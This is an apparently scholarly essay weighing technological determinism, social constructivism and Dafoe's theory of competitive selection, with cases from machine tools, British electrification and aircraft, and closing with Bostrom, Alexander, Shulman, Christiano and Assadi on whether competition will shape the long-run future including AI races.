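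Noble argued that managers preferred numerical control to record-playback partly because, at a time of bitter strikes, it promised to move decisions about the work from the shop floor to the office. Record-playback still depended on the machinist's skill. Noble also pointed to the role of the US Air Force, which wanted complex aircraft parts. It paid for the research and then bought more than a hundred of the machines for its contractors' factories, so numerical control became established before it had to succeed in an ordinary market. Noble also found that the machines did not give managers the control they had hoped for. Tapes contained errors and cutting tools wore down, so a machinist still had to watch and step in. At a General Electric plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, managers let operators run a group of the machines with little supervision. On Noble's account, they ended the experiment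 when the union wanted to extend it, because they feared losing control of the workforce.

Critics object that record-playback was never a full alternative to numerical control. Aircraft designers specified curved surfaces with mathematical formulas, and a machinist could hardly record a part that he could not cut accurately by hand. Noble could answer that most factories made much simpler parts. But nobody developed record-playback for long enough to show what it would have cost, so his evidence shows that managers cared about control, but not that they gave up profit for it.

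The Air Force's money protected numerical control from economic competition, but the Air Force spent it because of military competition with the Soviet Union. The protection did not last. In the 1970s cheap microprocessors let machinists write and correct programs at the machine itself. Japanese companies sold simple, inexpensive versions of these machines to small workshops, and in the early 1980s Japan overtook the United States as the largest producer of machine tools. American managers may have shaped the industry to their preferences for a generation, but they could not protect it from foreign rivals.

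### Talk of inevitability

Constructivists also have a moral and political reason for their view. A manager who says that new machines made redundancies unavoidable does not have to defend the redundancies as her own decision. The sociologist Sally Wyatt described this use of determinism in a 2008 essay, "Technological Determinism Is Dead; Long Live Technological Determinism". She warned scholars against dismissing determinism as merely crude, because it is part of a public discourse that puts technology "beyond political intervention and control". People now often talk about AI as if it were beyond such control.

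Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, quotes this warning and tries to explain how determinist talk has its effect. He calls determinism a governing mentality, a set of half-examined assumptions about what is open to political decision. MacKenzie and Wajcman had already warned that people who hold such assumptions ask only how to adapt. Dotson adds that policy then does follow technology, which makes the assumptions look correct. Drawing on the historian Shane Hamilton's work on American farming in the mid-twentieth century, he argues that powerful people used the word "agribusiness" to present large industrial farms as the next stage of progress, and that this helped to turn farm policy towards supporting such farms. On this account, the government helped to industrialise farming, even if nobody decided that every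 farm should mechanise.

Dotson extends the argument to "permissionless innovation", a phrase he traces to Vinton Cerf of Google. Adam Thierer of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, defines it as allowing experiments with new technologies by default and dealing with problems when they arise, unless someone makes a compelling case that the experiments will do serious harm. Dotson objects that this puts the burden of proof on the people who may be harmed, while companies and well-off customers get most of the benefit. For example, informal room letting through Airbnb can escape the hotel taxes that pay for safety inspections.

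Dotson recognises that Thierer's view is not determinism, since it treats the effects of new technology as uncertain. But Thierer's view differs from determinism more than Dotson allows. Anyone who fears that regulators will stifle an invention must believe they can, and so cannot think the invention inevitable. Dotson's objection to Thierer is therefore about who should decide and who should bear the risk, and it would apply even if nobody believed in determinism.

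Dotson also admits that people have reasons to feel powerless. His example is students who think they need Adderall, a drug for attention deficit disorder, because they are competing with one another for grades. Telling them that technology is a human choice would not remove the pressure. Only changing the conditions would do that, and people will not try until they believe change is possible, which Dotson calls a Catch-22.

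In *Power, Ideology, and Technological Determinism*, a published reply to Dotson, Hess (2015) shares Dotson's aim but thinks Dotson gives too much weight to ideas. Large corporations and conservative donors paid for think tanks and public relations firms that spread opposition to regulation, and "permissionless innovation" is one result. Hess argues that better arguments will not be enough to steer technology, because the opponents of change hold most of the resources. Social movements also need allies with their own power, and in energy policy he suggests small businesses, trade unions and technology companies.

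Neither Dotson nor Hess measures whether people who believe in inevitability object less, so that part of the moral argument is plausible but untested. A manager who says her rivals left her no choice may be making an excuse, but she may also be right.

### Threats and advantages

Rivalry remained in the cases of missiles and machine tools. In "Anarchy Is What States Make of It" (1992), the political scientist Alexander Wendt questioned whether it was inevitable. Many scholars of international relations hold that states have to arm because they live in anarchy, meaning that no authority above them can protect them. Wendt replied that anarchy alone does not determine whom a state fears. British nuclear missiles could have done terrible damage to the United States, but American planners worried about Soviet ones because they regarded Britain as a friend. In Wendt's view, states learn whom to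 fear from how they have treated one another. A first meeting between two strangers could lead to trust, but if one makes a gesture that the other takes as hostile, each may arm against the other until both have good reason to be afraid.

Wendt's argument is the strongest constructivist objection to explanations by competition. Dafoe's explanation requires a test that some groups pass and others fail. If Wendt is right, the test exists only because the groups treat one another as rivals, and what counts as an advantage depends on the kind of rivalry. A missile that can destroy silos helps a government that expects a nuclear war, but has little value against a neighbour with whom war has become unthinkable, as it now is between France and Germany.

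Wendt did not think that a state could escape military competition just by changing its mind, because each side's weapons confirm the other's fears. He also considered a predatory state, which can force its neighbours to arm however peaceful they are, because peace needs the consent of everyone within reach. A society that misreads a real threat may also be conquered. Dafoe's idea of vicarious selection, in which groups adapt in advance to a test they expect, accounts for both interpretation and this risk. A government acting alone may therefore be nearly as constrained in Wendt's account as in Dafoe's. The two differ more over what several governments could do if they changed their expectations together.

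### Long trends and unequal power

Constructivists explain designs better than they explain trends that last for centuries. Pinch and Bijker can explain why bicycles came to have low wheels and air tyres, but not why people travelled faster in 1900 than in 1800, and faster again in 2000. If the wishes of social groups decide what a technology becomes, and those wishes vary, we should expect the direction of technological change to vary too. A constructivist could answer that some trends last because nearly everyone likes speed and comfort, but that would not explain why farming spread, if it left most people less healthy for thousands of years.

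The choice of cases also favours the constructivist conclusion. Historians can study a dispute only if it left records, so they tend to choose technologies that people fought over rather than ones that everyone adopted without argument. The outcome was probably more open than usual in these disputed cases.

Other scholars accept the method's aims but think it neglects power. In *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* (1993), Paul Rosen complained that it says too little about the relevant groups and separates a machine's design from its wider social context. Hans Klein and Daniel Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology* (2002), objected that it gives too little attention to differences in power between groups, or to groups that never get a say. The bicycle illustrates both faults. Women had little say in the early designs, and makers catered for them only as they came to see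 them as customers. In the 1890s, as demand for tyres grew, King Leopold's agents in the Congo forced villagers to gather rubber. Those villagers took no part in any dispute about bicycles, so a historian who looked only for groups that argued over the design would miss them.

Taking account of power would correct this fault in the method, but it would also bring the method closer to the rival view, because the historian would have to ask how some groups gained more power than others. General Electric could choose how its machinists worked because it was a large and profitable company, and the US Air Force could pay for a new kind of machine tool because it served the richest state in the world. The company and the state both owed their positions partly to past success against competitors.

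## The view that competition selects what survives

Dafoe's theory of military-economic adaptationism is about how companies and states gain wealth and power and what they must do to keep them. It holds that strong, lasting competition makes sociotechnical systems increasingly well adapted to winning, even when the people living in them would prefer something else.

### Conditions and consequences

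The theory depends on three conditions. Groups must compete hard, and for long enough that small differences between them add up. New technology must make possible new ways of living or working. Some of these must make the groups that adopt them richer or stronger than their rivals. Whether people enjoy a new arrangement affects its survival only to the extent that unhappy people work or fight badly.

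Where these conditions hold, Dafoe expects advantageous arrangements to spread at the expense of others, because the groups that have them grow, conquer or attract imitators. He also expects the typical arrangement to become better adapted to competition over time. If competition keeps rewarding the same trait, such as speed or firepower, that trait will trend upward over the long run.

Rivalry alone is therefore not enough to sustain a trend. During the 1940s and 1950s, air forces spent heavily on speed because a faster aircraft could catch a slower one or escape it. By 1960 guided missiles could reach any bomber in service, and in 1961 the United States cancelled plans to deploy the B-70, a bomber that would have flown at three times the speed of sound. American designers turned to low-altitude flight and later to stealth. The Cold War was as tense as before, but greater speed no longer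 gave an advantage, which helps to explain why aircraft speeds levelled off.

The farmer who keeps her horses can come under pressure even if she takes no part in the rivalry. In 1958 the agricultural economist Willard Cochrane described this process as a treadmill. The first farmers to buy a better machine grow the same wheat at lower cost and make extra profit for a few seasons. As others follow, the harvest grows and the price of wheat falls. The farmer with horses now earns less for each bushel, though nothing on her farm has changed. She may eventually have to buy a tractor, find another income or sell her land, often to a neighbour who has a tractor and wants more fields to use it on. Dafoe described the same two outcomes to 80,000 Hours, saying that groups that decline an advantage either adopt it later under pressure or lose their resources to groups that have it.

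### Social groups as the selector

Dafoe presents his theory as one case of a more general theory, sociotechnical selectionism, in which people try out different arrangements and a selector determines which ones last. Pinch and Bijker's history of the bicycle is another case, where the selector is the judgements of social groups. When a bad choice can ruin a company or a state, people still judge first, but competition then selects among the groups according to those judgements.

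Only mild constructivism fits this scheme. A constructivist who thinks a design works only in the sense that people agree it works could not accept a selection process, such as bankruptcy, that operates regardless of what people agree on.

A theory that allows any selector also has almost no content, since fashion or royal decree could do the selecting as well as war. The theory gains content from Dafoe's further claim that wealth and force outweigh other selectors over long periods. That claim can conflict with constructivism. If the judgements of social groups decide which technologies survive, as constructivists hold, societies with different values should keep different technologies for as long as their values differ, even when they trade with and fight one another. If competition decides, these societies should become more alike in whatever affects wealth and war, but still differ in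 matters such as music and cooking, where differences have little effect on either.

### How fast a small advantage spreads

An invented example shows how much depends on time. Suppose that groups with some new technology own 1 per cent of a region's wealth. Their wealth grows by 3 per cent a year and everyone else's by 1 per cent, so the adopters have an advantage of 2 percentage points. Dividing the adopters' wealth by everyone else's gives their odds, which begin at 1 to 99. After t years the odds have multiplied by e^(0.02t), where e is about 2.718. The adopters own half of the total when the odds reach 1 to 1, and so

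e^(0.02t) = 99, which gives t = ln(99) / 0.02 ≈ 230 years.

With an advantage of only 0.2 points, the same change takes about 2,300 years.

Even the larger advantage is hard to notice at first. After a century the adopters own about 7 per cent, and a lifelong resident of the region would probably think of the technology as a minority habit. Their share reaches half after another 130 years and 99 per cent after a further 230. The groups that held back need not have failed. If they grow at 1 per cent a year, they are ten times as rich after 230 years. They lose only their share, unless the adopters can use their greater wealth to take customers or territory from them.

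Imitation makes the process much faster. Suppose that each year some of the remaining groups copy the adopters, at a rate of 8 per cent multiplied by the adopters' share of the total. This adds 0.08 to the 0.02 in the formula, and the adopters reach half of the total in 46 years. Tractors took roughly half a century to replace horses on American farms. Differences in growth alone would have taken far longer, so most of the change must have come from farmers who switched or sold their farms.

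If the rivalry ended after a hundred years and adopters stopped growing faster than non-adopters, their share would stay at about 7 per cent unless people switched for other reasons. A tax or rule that removed the whole advantage at the outset would keep it at 1 per cent. A rule that removed nine-tenths of the advantage would only postpone the outcome from 230 years to 2,300, but for a government that plans a few decades ahead, that delay is nearly as good as a ban.

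The example assumes that the advantage stays the same for centuries, but few technologies last that long before something better replaces them. Small advantages therefore probably have little effect on long-run outcomes, and the theory should apply best to large advantages and to a few very durable changes, above all farming. Farming took about three thousand years to spread across Europe from the south-east, averaging roughly one kilometre a year. Studies of ancient DNA have shown that the first farmers in most of Europe descended largely from people who had come from Anatolia, so farming spread largely through migration rather than through foragers adopting it. Farmers had more children than foragers and could feed more people on the same land, so their way of life could spread even though it probably left most of them less healthy.

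### Layers of selection

People can usually do as they like on a small scale. Dafoe's example for 80,000 Hours was a new kind of art. Its makers need nobody's approval to begin, but to spread it everywhere they need money, and any groups that dislike it must be too weak to stop them. He arranges such constraints in layers. Psychology is at the bottom, since an idea has to appeal to someone, and culture is above it, since others have to take the idea up. Economic competition comes next, because every way of living needs resources. Military competition is above that, because a neighbour with a stronger army can end even an economically successful way of life. In his doctoral work, Dafoe put the environment at the top, since a society can outdo all its rivals and still exhaust the soil or water it depends on.

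Competition at the higher layers happens less often but can undo success at the lower ones. Song China was probably the richest society in the world in the early twelfth century, with a large iron industry and gunpowder weapons. Invaders from Manchuria took its northern half in 1127, and the Mongols took the rest by 1279. The term "military-economic" obscures such cases, in which wealth and military strength did not go together. The two have been more closely linked since armies came to depend on factories, so the theory should fit recent centuries better than the age of mounted archers.

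Military competition can also punish small differences severely, because what counts in war is strength relative to the enemy's. *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) includes a model of early polities in which a polity of power F that attacks one of power G wins with probability

F^a / (F^a + G^a).

The exponent a determines how much a difference in strength affects each side's chance of winning. An attacker that is 10 per cent stronger than its opponent wins 52 per cent of the time if a is 1, and 72 per cent of the time if a is 10. In the second case, the weaker side has only about a 2 per cent chance of winning three such wars in a row. A difference in growth takes centuries to shift half a region's wealth, whereas a lost war can transfer all of a state's land in one summer. A state that has improved steadily may be in more danger than before if its neighbours have improved faster.

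The result depends on the exponent, which the modeller chooses. Mountains, seas and strong fortresses would lower it, and alliances can fully offset a difference in strength. Small and weak states have survived between large ones for centuries, so one cannot assume that a 10 per cent disadvantage was usually fatal.

### Wind tunnels

Most people never face these tests directly. Wars are rare in any one place, and a manager may spend a career at companies that never come near bankruptcy. Dafoe argues that people still adapt in advance to tests they expect, a process he calls vicarious selection. He took the idea from Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of technology. In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), Vincenti drew on the psychologist Donald Campbell, who had argued that thinking lets an animal try out an action without suffering the consequences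 of a mistake.

Vincenti studied aircraft design, where a wind tunnel lets engineers reject most bad wings as small models instead of building full aeroplanes to see which ones crash. In 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright's second glider gave much less lift than they had expected from published tables. That autumn they built a wooden wind tunnel about six feet long and tested some 200 wing shapes in it. They designed their next glider from the results, and it flew well. Real flight still determined what a wing had to do, but the brothers had met most of those requirements in the tunnel.

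A test of this kind is useful only if it resembles the real one. Air flows differently around a small model in slow air than around a full-sized wing, and thin wings seemed best in small early wind tunnels. For much of the First World War, designers on both sides used thin wings braced with wires. In 1917, German researchers with a larger tunnel found that thick wings did better at full scale, and Anthony Fokker's fighters of 1917 and 1918 had them. Combat corrected the mistake that the small tunnels had helped to cause, and Fokker's D.VII was so successful that the Allies demanded it by name in the armistice terms.

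Governments can't test their choices as well as engineers can test a design in a wind tunnel. They rely on military exercises, reports on foreign armies and figures for other countries' output, and they may wait decades to learn whether they drew the right conclusions. A government can therefore spend heavily on preparing for a test that never comes, or prepare for the wrong one. Through this vicarious selection, people adapt to competition even in quiet times, but what they adapt to also depends on fears and fashions.

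### How Britain came to have a grid

Dafoe's main example of a choice that became too costly is local electricity supply in Britain, which he takes from Hughes's history of British electricity. His 2015 article dates the move away from local supply to the First World War, but in his interview with 80,000 Hours he said that local supply lasted until the Second.

From the 1880s, local councils and private companies each supplied electricity in a small area. Hughes, in *Managing Change*, counts 327 local authorities and 230 companies in 1916. London had about 70 power stations, which between them used ten frequencies and 24 voltages, so a motor made for one district might overheat in another. Larger networks were cheaper to run because the most efficient stations could work day and night while older ones met the peaks. Homes, factories and trams also needed power at different hours, so one set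 of generators could serve them all. The consulting engineer Charles Merz had shown this around Newcastle, where by 1916 a single system served 1,400 square miles.

Under free competition, larger electricity systems should have driven out the small ones, but the law prevented this. According to Works in Progress' *How the world's first electric grid was built*, a series of Acts confined each company to its own area and gave the local council the right to buy it at book value after 42 years. Investors had little reason to build up a business that a council could take over once it became profitable. In 1905, Merz backed a scheme to supply the whole of London, but local interests defeated it in Parliament.

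The First World War made this arrangement more expensive. Coal prices more than doubled, and factories gave up their own generators and asked for a public supply. Works in Progress reports that demand for electricity grew more in four years than in the previous 32. Neighbouring systems began to connect to support one another. In a 1917 report, Merz warned that a struggle for industrial supremacy would follow the military one, and noted that American workers had more electric power available to them than British workers did.

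Members of Parliament still objected to compulsion, and the Electricity (Supply) Act of 1919 only encouraged local systems to join together, as Invention & Technology's *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came* records. The Act's commissioners had to rely on persuasion, and most suppliers did not want to work with their competitors. In 1924 the government asked a committee under the industrialist Lord Weir to look at the problem again. The committee printed a table in which Britain used less electricity per head than Tasmania and Shanghai. Merz's firm forecast that a national network would make electricity 42 per cent cheaper to generate by 1932 than in 1925. Parliament passed a stronger Act in 1926, and the grid began operating in 1933. It changed little during the Second World War, and a Labour government nationalised it afterwards.

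The First World War is therefore the better of Dafoe's two dates, but it marks only the start of the change. The costly local system lasted for several years after the war, until Parliament replaced it. Nobody had conquered Britain, and most of the small suppliers had not gone bankrupt. Ministers and engineers compared the country with its rivals and acted on what they expected to happen, which fits Dafoe's idea of vicarious selection.

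A constructivist could tell the same story with more emphasis on Merz's advocacy. Merz had wanted larger networks for more than ten years before he wrote about national survival, so the war may have given him a better argument for what he already believed. Lloyd George had told him years earlier that electricity supply was a matter of politics, and Hughes shows Merz choosing his words for Parliament with care. Someone had to persuade Parliament, and a less able advocate might have taken longer.

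Developments abroad suggest that Merz's skill was not the main cause. In Bavaria the engineer Oskar von Miller planned a regional network during the same war, and it was carrying power by 1924. Germany, Soviet Russia and the United States all considered large interconnected systems at about the same time. Rivalry could explain this, but so could the technology, since engineers everywhere had learned to send power over long distances at high voltage and could see the savings.

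The United States does not fit either explanation well. Kiesling and Clay argue in *Innovation, Interconnection, and Institutions* that large integrated systems would have been cheaper and more reliable there from about the First World War. The difficulty of coordinating many companies and the costs of dealing with the state commissions that regulated them hindered such systems. Yet the United States remained the leading industrial power. Competition between countries rewards their total strength, so a country with enough other advantages can sustain an inefficient industry for a long time.

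It is also unclear which kind of competition mattered in Britain. Coleman (2019), in *Security of Supply*, disputes accounts that treat electrification simply as a search for economic efficiency, and argues that secure energy had been a key aim of British policy since the First World War. If that is right, the planners had military as well as economic needs in mind. When air raids damaged power stations in south-east England during the Second World War, the grid meant that stations in south Wales could make up some of the loss.

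The details of the grid owed much to history and politics. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) concludes from Hughes's longer book, *Networks of Power*, that such systems develop in a contingent and path-dependent way. The national board chose a frequency of 50 cycles a second because most British equipment and most of Europe already used it, and manufacturers wanted to export. Merz's system in the north-east, among the best in the country, ran at 40. Its owners and customers resisted the conversion, whose estimated cost had reached £9 million by 1930, until the government contributed money meant for relieving unemployment. Japan never standardized, and its east and west still use different frequencies. Competition may have pushed countries towards large networks, but it did not determine which frequency they used.

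### Where competition is weak

Dafoe limits the theory in two ways that matter for the present. States now conquer one another far less often, so military competition selects among them less often. Markets also differ in how much inefficiency hurts a firm, and regulated markets constrain people least. In British electricity before 1926, for example, the law protected each supplier from others that could have undercut it.

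In the interview, Rob Wiblin argued that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, so fear of invasion hardly affects its housing policy. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined greatly and that the world shares much more of a common culture than it did a century ago. But he thought some pressure remained, because politicians still accept reforms when warned that their country may fall behind an adversary. Dafoe returned to the subject with Morgan MacInnes and Ben Garfinkel in *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), an article on how competitive pressure and technology affect the internal structure of states.

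His reply depends entirely on vicarious selection. If states almost never disappear, a warning about an adversary may work because the danger is real, or because voters and officials have inherited a fear from a more violent age. If the fear is inherited, the pressure should fade as people learn that nothing happens to countries that ignore it. Countries could also become similar through a shared world culture rather than competition. Two countries may build the same kind of airport because their planners trained at the same universities, without any country having to lose out.

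### Explanations that fit too easily

In 1979 the evolutionary biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that their colleagues would invent a use for any feature of an animal and, if that use proved wrong, invent another. A historian can similarly make any outcome fit the theory that competition selects which technologies survive. If a state adopted a new weapon, she can say that competition forced it to. If no enemy was near, she can say that the state was preparing for one. If the state declined the weapon, she can say that competition was too weak.

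Dafoe recognises this danger and includes some safeguards. He states the conditions under which the theory should hold, so that a critic can check whether competition was strong and lasting. He also requires an explanation to show how a group gained or lost resources because of what it adopted. He told 80,000 Hours that Moore's law and other long trends are not enough evidence on their own, so he looked for a society that had moved against what competition rewarded. He chose Tokugawa Japan, which kept most Westerners out until American warships arrived in 1853. In most other cases, he said, people had already internalised the outside pressure or had copied powerful neighbours because they admired them, which makes the causes hard to separate.

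The political scientist Samuel Bagg doubts that this approach is useful for everyday research. He thinks it quite likely that Darwinian principles apply to human societies at some level of abstraction, but denies that social scientists must therefore change how they work. Hughes's account of British electricity gives some support to his doubt, because it explains the grid through engineers, laws and local politics, without any theory of selection. Selection becomes useful for explaining why several countries moved the same way at once, though there are competing explanations for that too.

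Vicarious selection makes the theory very hard to refute from a single case. Dafoe concedes in the interview that someone else could describe what he calls adaptation to a military threat as an ideology of military greatness. The documents would probably look the same either way, since officials who believe in national greatness also write about threats. In the British case, the theory would count as confirmed whether Parliament wanted cheaper power or safer power.

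Writers on technology most often apply vicarious selection in single-case histories, which cannot refute it. Comparing many cases can, provided that researchers decide beforehand how to measure danger. If the theory is right, countries with hostile neighbours should adopt useful military technology sooner than sheltered countries with the same beliefs. Groups that prepare for the wrong test should lose ground when the real one comes, as designers of thin-winged fighters did. Where a threat disappears for good, people should gradually stop making sacrifices to meet it. If sheltered and exposed countries behaved alike, that would be strong evidence against the theory, because competition could no longer explain their behaviour. Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, has run statistical tests of related claims.

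### White's open door

Lynn White did not consider himself a determinist, though critics took his account of the stirrup as a model of determinism. He wrote in *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962) that a new device "merely opens a door; it does not compel one to enter". People have quoted the remark against determinists ever since, but Dafoe accepts it as a description of technology and adds that military-economic competition "forces us through". The first group to adopt a technology does so by choice, and others follow because that group can now undersell or defeat them. How long others can hold out depends on whether that group can reach them. Britain's small electricity suppliers held out for about forty years, for as long as Parliament kept their competitors out.

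## The view that choice depends on changing the rules of competition

Parliament could protect Britain's small electricity suppliers from competitors because it made the law for all of them. States have no such authority above them, so a government that gives up an advantage cannot be sure that others will do the same. Several writers have concluded that competition will keep shaping the long-run future, whatever people want, until someone can set rules that bind every competitor. Critics reply that people with almost any values can compete now and act on those values later.

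### Bostrom's case for a singleton

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom questioned the assumption that evolution will keep producing valuable things because it produced human beings. Evolution favours whatever leaves the most copies, which may not be something people value.

Bostrom imagined a society of uploads, minds that run on computers and are made by scanning human brains in detail. Uploads could copy themselves quickly, so selection could change their population within years. In one scenario, uploads hand over mental tasks to standard software modules that perform them better. Those that hand over more can afford more copies, until the economy consists of modules trading with one another and perhaps nobody is conscious. In the other, uploads stay conscious but work all the time, because those that still play, joke or make music fall behind.

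Evolution gave people these tastes, which seems to count against the second scenario. Dancing well or telling a good joke may have helped our ancestors win mates and allies, since a sick or slow-witted person would struggle to fake either. Bostrom answered that such displays help only while there is no more efficient way to prove one's quality. If employers could test an upload's abilities directly, dancing would give it no advantage.

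Bostrom thought a society could control its own evolution either by preventing agents that care only about multiplying from arising, or by taxing them and subsidising agents with other interests. Either policy would slow the growth of a country that adopted it alone. He therefore thought that control would require a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) argued that a singleton could solve coordination problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve, but that it could be good, bad or neutral.

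A singleton could be a government, but Bostrom also counts a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten, or a moral code that spreads because it tells people to favour those who follow it. This broad definition makes the remedy less alarming, but it also makes the claim that we need a singleton less informative. If a shared moral code is enough, almost any lasting solution to the problem would count as one.

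### The general form of the trap

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander gave the worry its best-known form in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). The essay describes a process that makes competitors give up what they value. Alexander called this process Moloch, borrowing the name of an ancient god of child sacrifice from a poem by Allen Ginsberg.

One of his examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month before pollution. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so together the farms lose all their profit. If every farmer runs a filter, which costs $300 a month, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own waste, so he earns $999 while the others earn $699. He gains $299 by switching off no matter how many others have done the same, and if every farmer reasons this way, they all earn nothing again.

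Each farmer in this example has a reason to pollute from the start, so the farmers would ruin themselves even without selection. Alexander's general trap adds selection. Competitors who sacrifice something they care about for an advantage prosper, and the rest copy them or fail. Everyone ends up about as competitive as before but without the thing they gave up.

Alexander knew that most of life is not like this, and he offered four reasons. People often have resources to spare. There are physical limits to what a competitor can sacrifice, since exhausted workers produce less. Competition often rewards people for serving others, as when shops compete for customers. Finally, people can coordinate, which was the only one of the four he expected to survive much more powerful technology. He hoped for a "Gardener", an authority strong enough to hold competition back and devoted to human values.

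His argument is weakest where it treats competition as nearly perfect, because a company with loyal customers or a patent can keep an expensive practice for decades.

### Value erosion and the great powers

In *AI Governance*, a 2022 handbook chapter, Dafoe calls this kind of loss "value erosion". He points out that the pressure that leads developers in a race to neglect safety, a common fear, also applies to any other value that is a disadvantage in a high-stakes contest, such as privacy or equality. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing show how the argument reaches politicians. If anyone proposed breaking up Facebook, he planned to answer that doing so would strengthen Chinese companies.

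Many people doubt value erosion because life has improved so much during two centuries of fierce competition. Dafoe replies that industry made human labour more productive, and that a state needed educated and fairly free citizens to be rich and strong. On this view, competition rewarded governments for treating people well, but it could stop doing so if machines replaced most workers and rulers no longer needed popular support. Oil states offer a partial test, since their governments can fund themselves from oil exports instead of their citizens' work. They are less often democratic than other countries with similar incomes, though political scientists dispute whether oil is the cause.

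Taxes and laws can in principle protect such values within a country, but Dafoe considers the rivalry between great powers among the hardest things to govern. The world spends about $2 trillion a year on armed forces. Even though governments agree that they want to avoid nuclear war, they have not managed to reduce the world's nuclear arsenal to the low hundreds.

Dafoe estimates how much danger rivals might accept by using a model of an auction in which both bidders pay, whoever wins. The bids stand for risks of disaster. In the version he cites, each bidder pays on average a third of what the prize is worth to it. By this reasoning, if a leader thinks winning a race for powerful AI would be as good as nuclear war would be bad, she could rationally accept a one in three chance of nuclear war.

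The figure of a third assumes that neither bidder is sure how much the other wants the prize. If both know the prize is worth the same to each, the standard result is that each pays half its value on average. Bidders in an auction also pay separately, whereas a nuclear war would destroy both countries at once. The model is therefore better evidence that sensible leaders might take terrible risks than of how large those risks would be. Dafoe thinks real leaders could do worse, because each may believe that their own side is careful and the other reckless.

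He proposes changing "the rules of the game" so that those who create a risk also bear its consequences. Rivals would have to agree on what is too dangerous, find a way to check on one another, and punish cheating. He suggests that specialised international bodies could do some of this and, in the most extreme case, could control dangerous materials themselves, as American officials proposed for atomic energy in 1946. The history of arms control bears on whether rivals can reach such agreements.

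### Competing now and acting on values later

A group that spends something on what it values may lose very little by it. Suppose that two groups start out equal and one of them grows at 3 per cent a year, roughly the rate that Bostrom (2009) gives for the world economy over the preceding three decades. The other spends a tenth of its growth on things it cares about, and so grows at 2.7 per cent. The difference is 0.3 percentage points, and the slower group falls to half its rival's size after

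ln(2) / 0.003 ≈ 231 years.

If expansion ends after 100 years, the slower group has e^(−0.3), or about 74 per cent, of its rival's size. After 1,000 years it would have 5 per cent. The length of the expansion therefore matters as much as how much the group's values slow its growth.

A patient group could do better still by spending nothing on its values until the race was over, which would let it keep level with its rival. In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman applied this idea to the extreme case of two civilisations spreading through space. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with people leading happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand. The Eudaimonians could keep pace by putting off spending on happiness until the expansion was over, so the Locusts would not necessarily win almost everything.

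Shulman argued that the two would expand almost equally fast. Each would send out machines that copy themselves at every star they reach. These machines would have to carry huge stores of information anyway, so an added instruction to create happy lives once expansion was over might slow them by only one part in a trillion. Over a journey of 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, a smaller delay than an unlucky meteorite could cause.

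If space were endless, even that difference would eventually decide the outcome. But the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so the race has an end. As unclaimed stars run out, the Eudaimonians also gain less from burning resources for extra speed and can begin to use those resources for what they value.

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI safety, made a related argument in 2013. If agents with different long-term aims all see that they need influence to achieve them, they will pursue influence in much the same way. Selection then favours patience over impatience, but does little to favour one long-term aim over another. In "The Strategy-Stealing Assumption" (2019), Christiano argued that people who begin with 99 per cent of the world's resources could expect to keep 99 per cent of the influence over its future if they could copy any successful strategy a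 rival discovered. Much of the essay is about how this might fail. For example, people need air and food while they wait, and a machine rival may not. Dafoe also cites Christiano among those who worry about value erosion, so someone can accept the deferral argument without thinking the danger is small.

The reply assumes that a group keeps what it has gained. In the worked example, the slower group is 74 per cent of its rival's size after a century of peaceful growth, but that may not be enough to survive a war. In the model from *Why we live in hierarchies*, a group at that disadvantage would win 43 per cent of its wars if the exponent were 1, and only 5 per cent if it were 10. A patient group that spent nothing on its values would avoid this disadvantage. But if its rivals remained dangerous after expansion ended, it would have to keep arming and could never start spending on its values.

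The group must also keep its values while it waits. Foragers might take up farming to hold their land against farmers, intending to go back to foraging once they were safe. Within a few generations, there would be too many of them for foraging to feed. Their grandchildren would own fields and herds, and few would know how to forage or want to. Shulman's machines avoid this problem because they can compare copies of their instructions and correct errors. Human institutions have no method as reliable, and a company or army that has promoted its best competitors for a century will probably have leaders who like competing.

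Some values cannot be pursued later. A civilisation can postpone creating happy lives, but it cannot abandon a language for 300 years and then resume it as a living tongue. Nor can it put off preserving an animal species or protecting the freedom of people alive today. The deferral argument is therefore strongest for someone who cares about the total amount of good in the very long run, and weakest for someone who wants to preserve a particular way of life.

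### An unchosen future

Assadi (2023), in *Will humanity choose its future?*, defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad, and the definition excludes competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections.

Assadi writes that competition could settle into a stable pattern that nobody can leave. It could also change what people want, so that even if they later gained control of their future, they would no longer choose what their ancestors would have chosen. This second possibility directly threatens the deferral argument, because the people who eventually used the resources might not want what the people who had saved them wanted.

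In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, the host asked why harsh competition should return when incomes have stayed well above subsistence for two centuries. Assadi answered that incomes are high because economies have grown faster than populations. He expects growth to slow eventually, because most tasks probably have a best method allowed by the laws of nature, and improvements become harder to find as people approach it. If population then kept growing, people might again live close to subsistence, with little to spare for anything that did not help them survive.

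The population half of this argument is more doubtful. The host objected that nobody would prefer such a world. Assadi mentioned the common argument that groups with many children, such as the Amish, must eventually make up most of the population, but also recommended a paper by the economist Kevin Kuruc and others that disputes it. Digital minds would be a stronger case because a few owners could make many copies of them without anyone else's agreement, but nobody knows whether such minds will exist.

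Few technologies now keep their advantage long enough for small differences to add up, but Assadi points out that this could change if technology stopped improving. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians can relax once growth ends, whereas Assadi suggests that the pressure may then become permanent. Which of them is right depends largely on whether people can then keep what they own without fighting for it.

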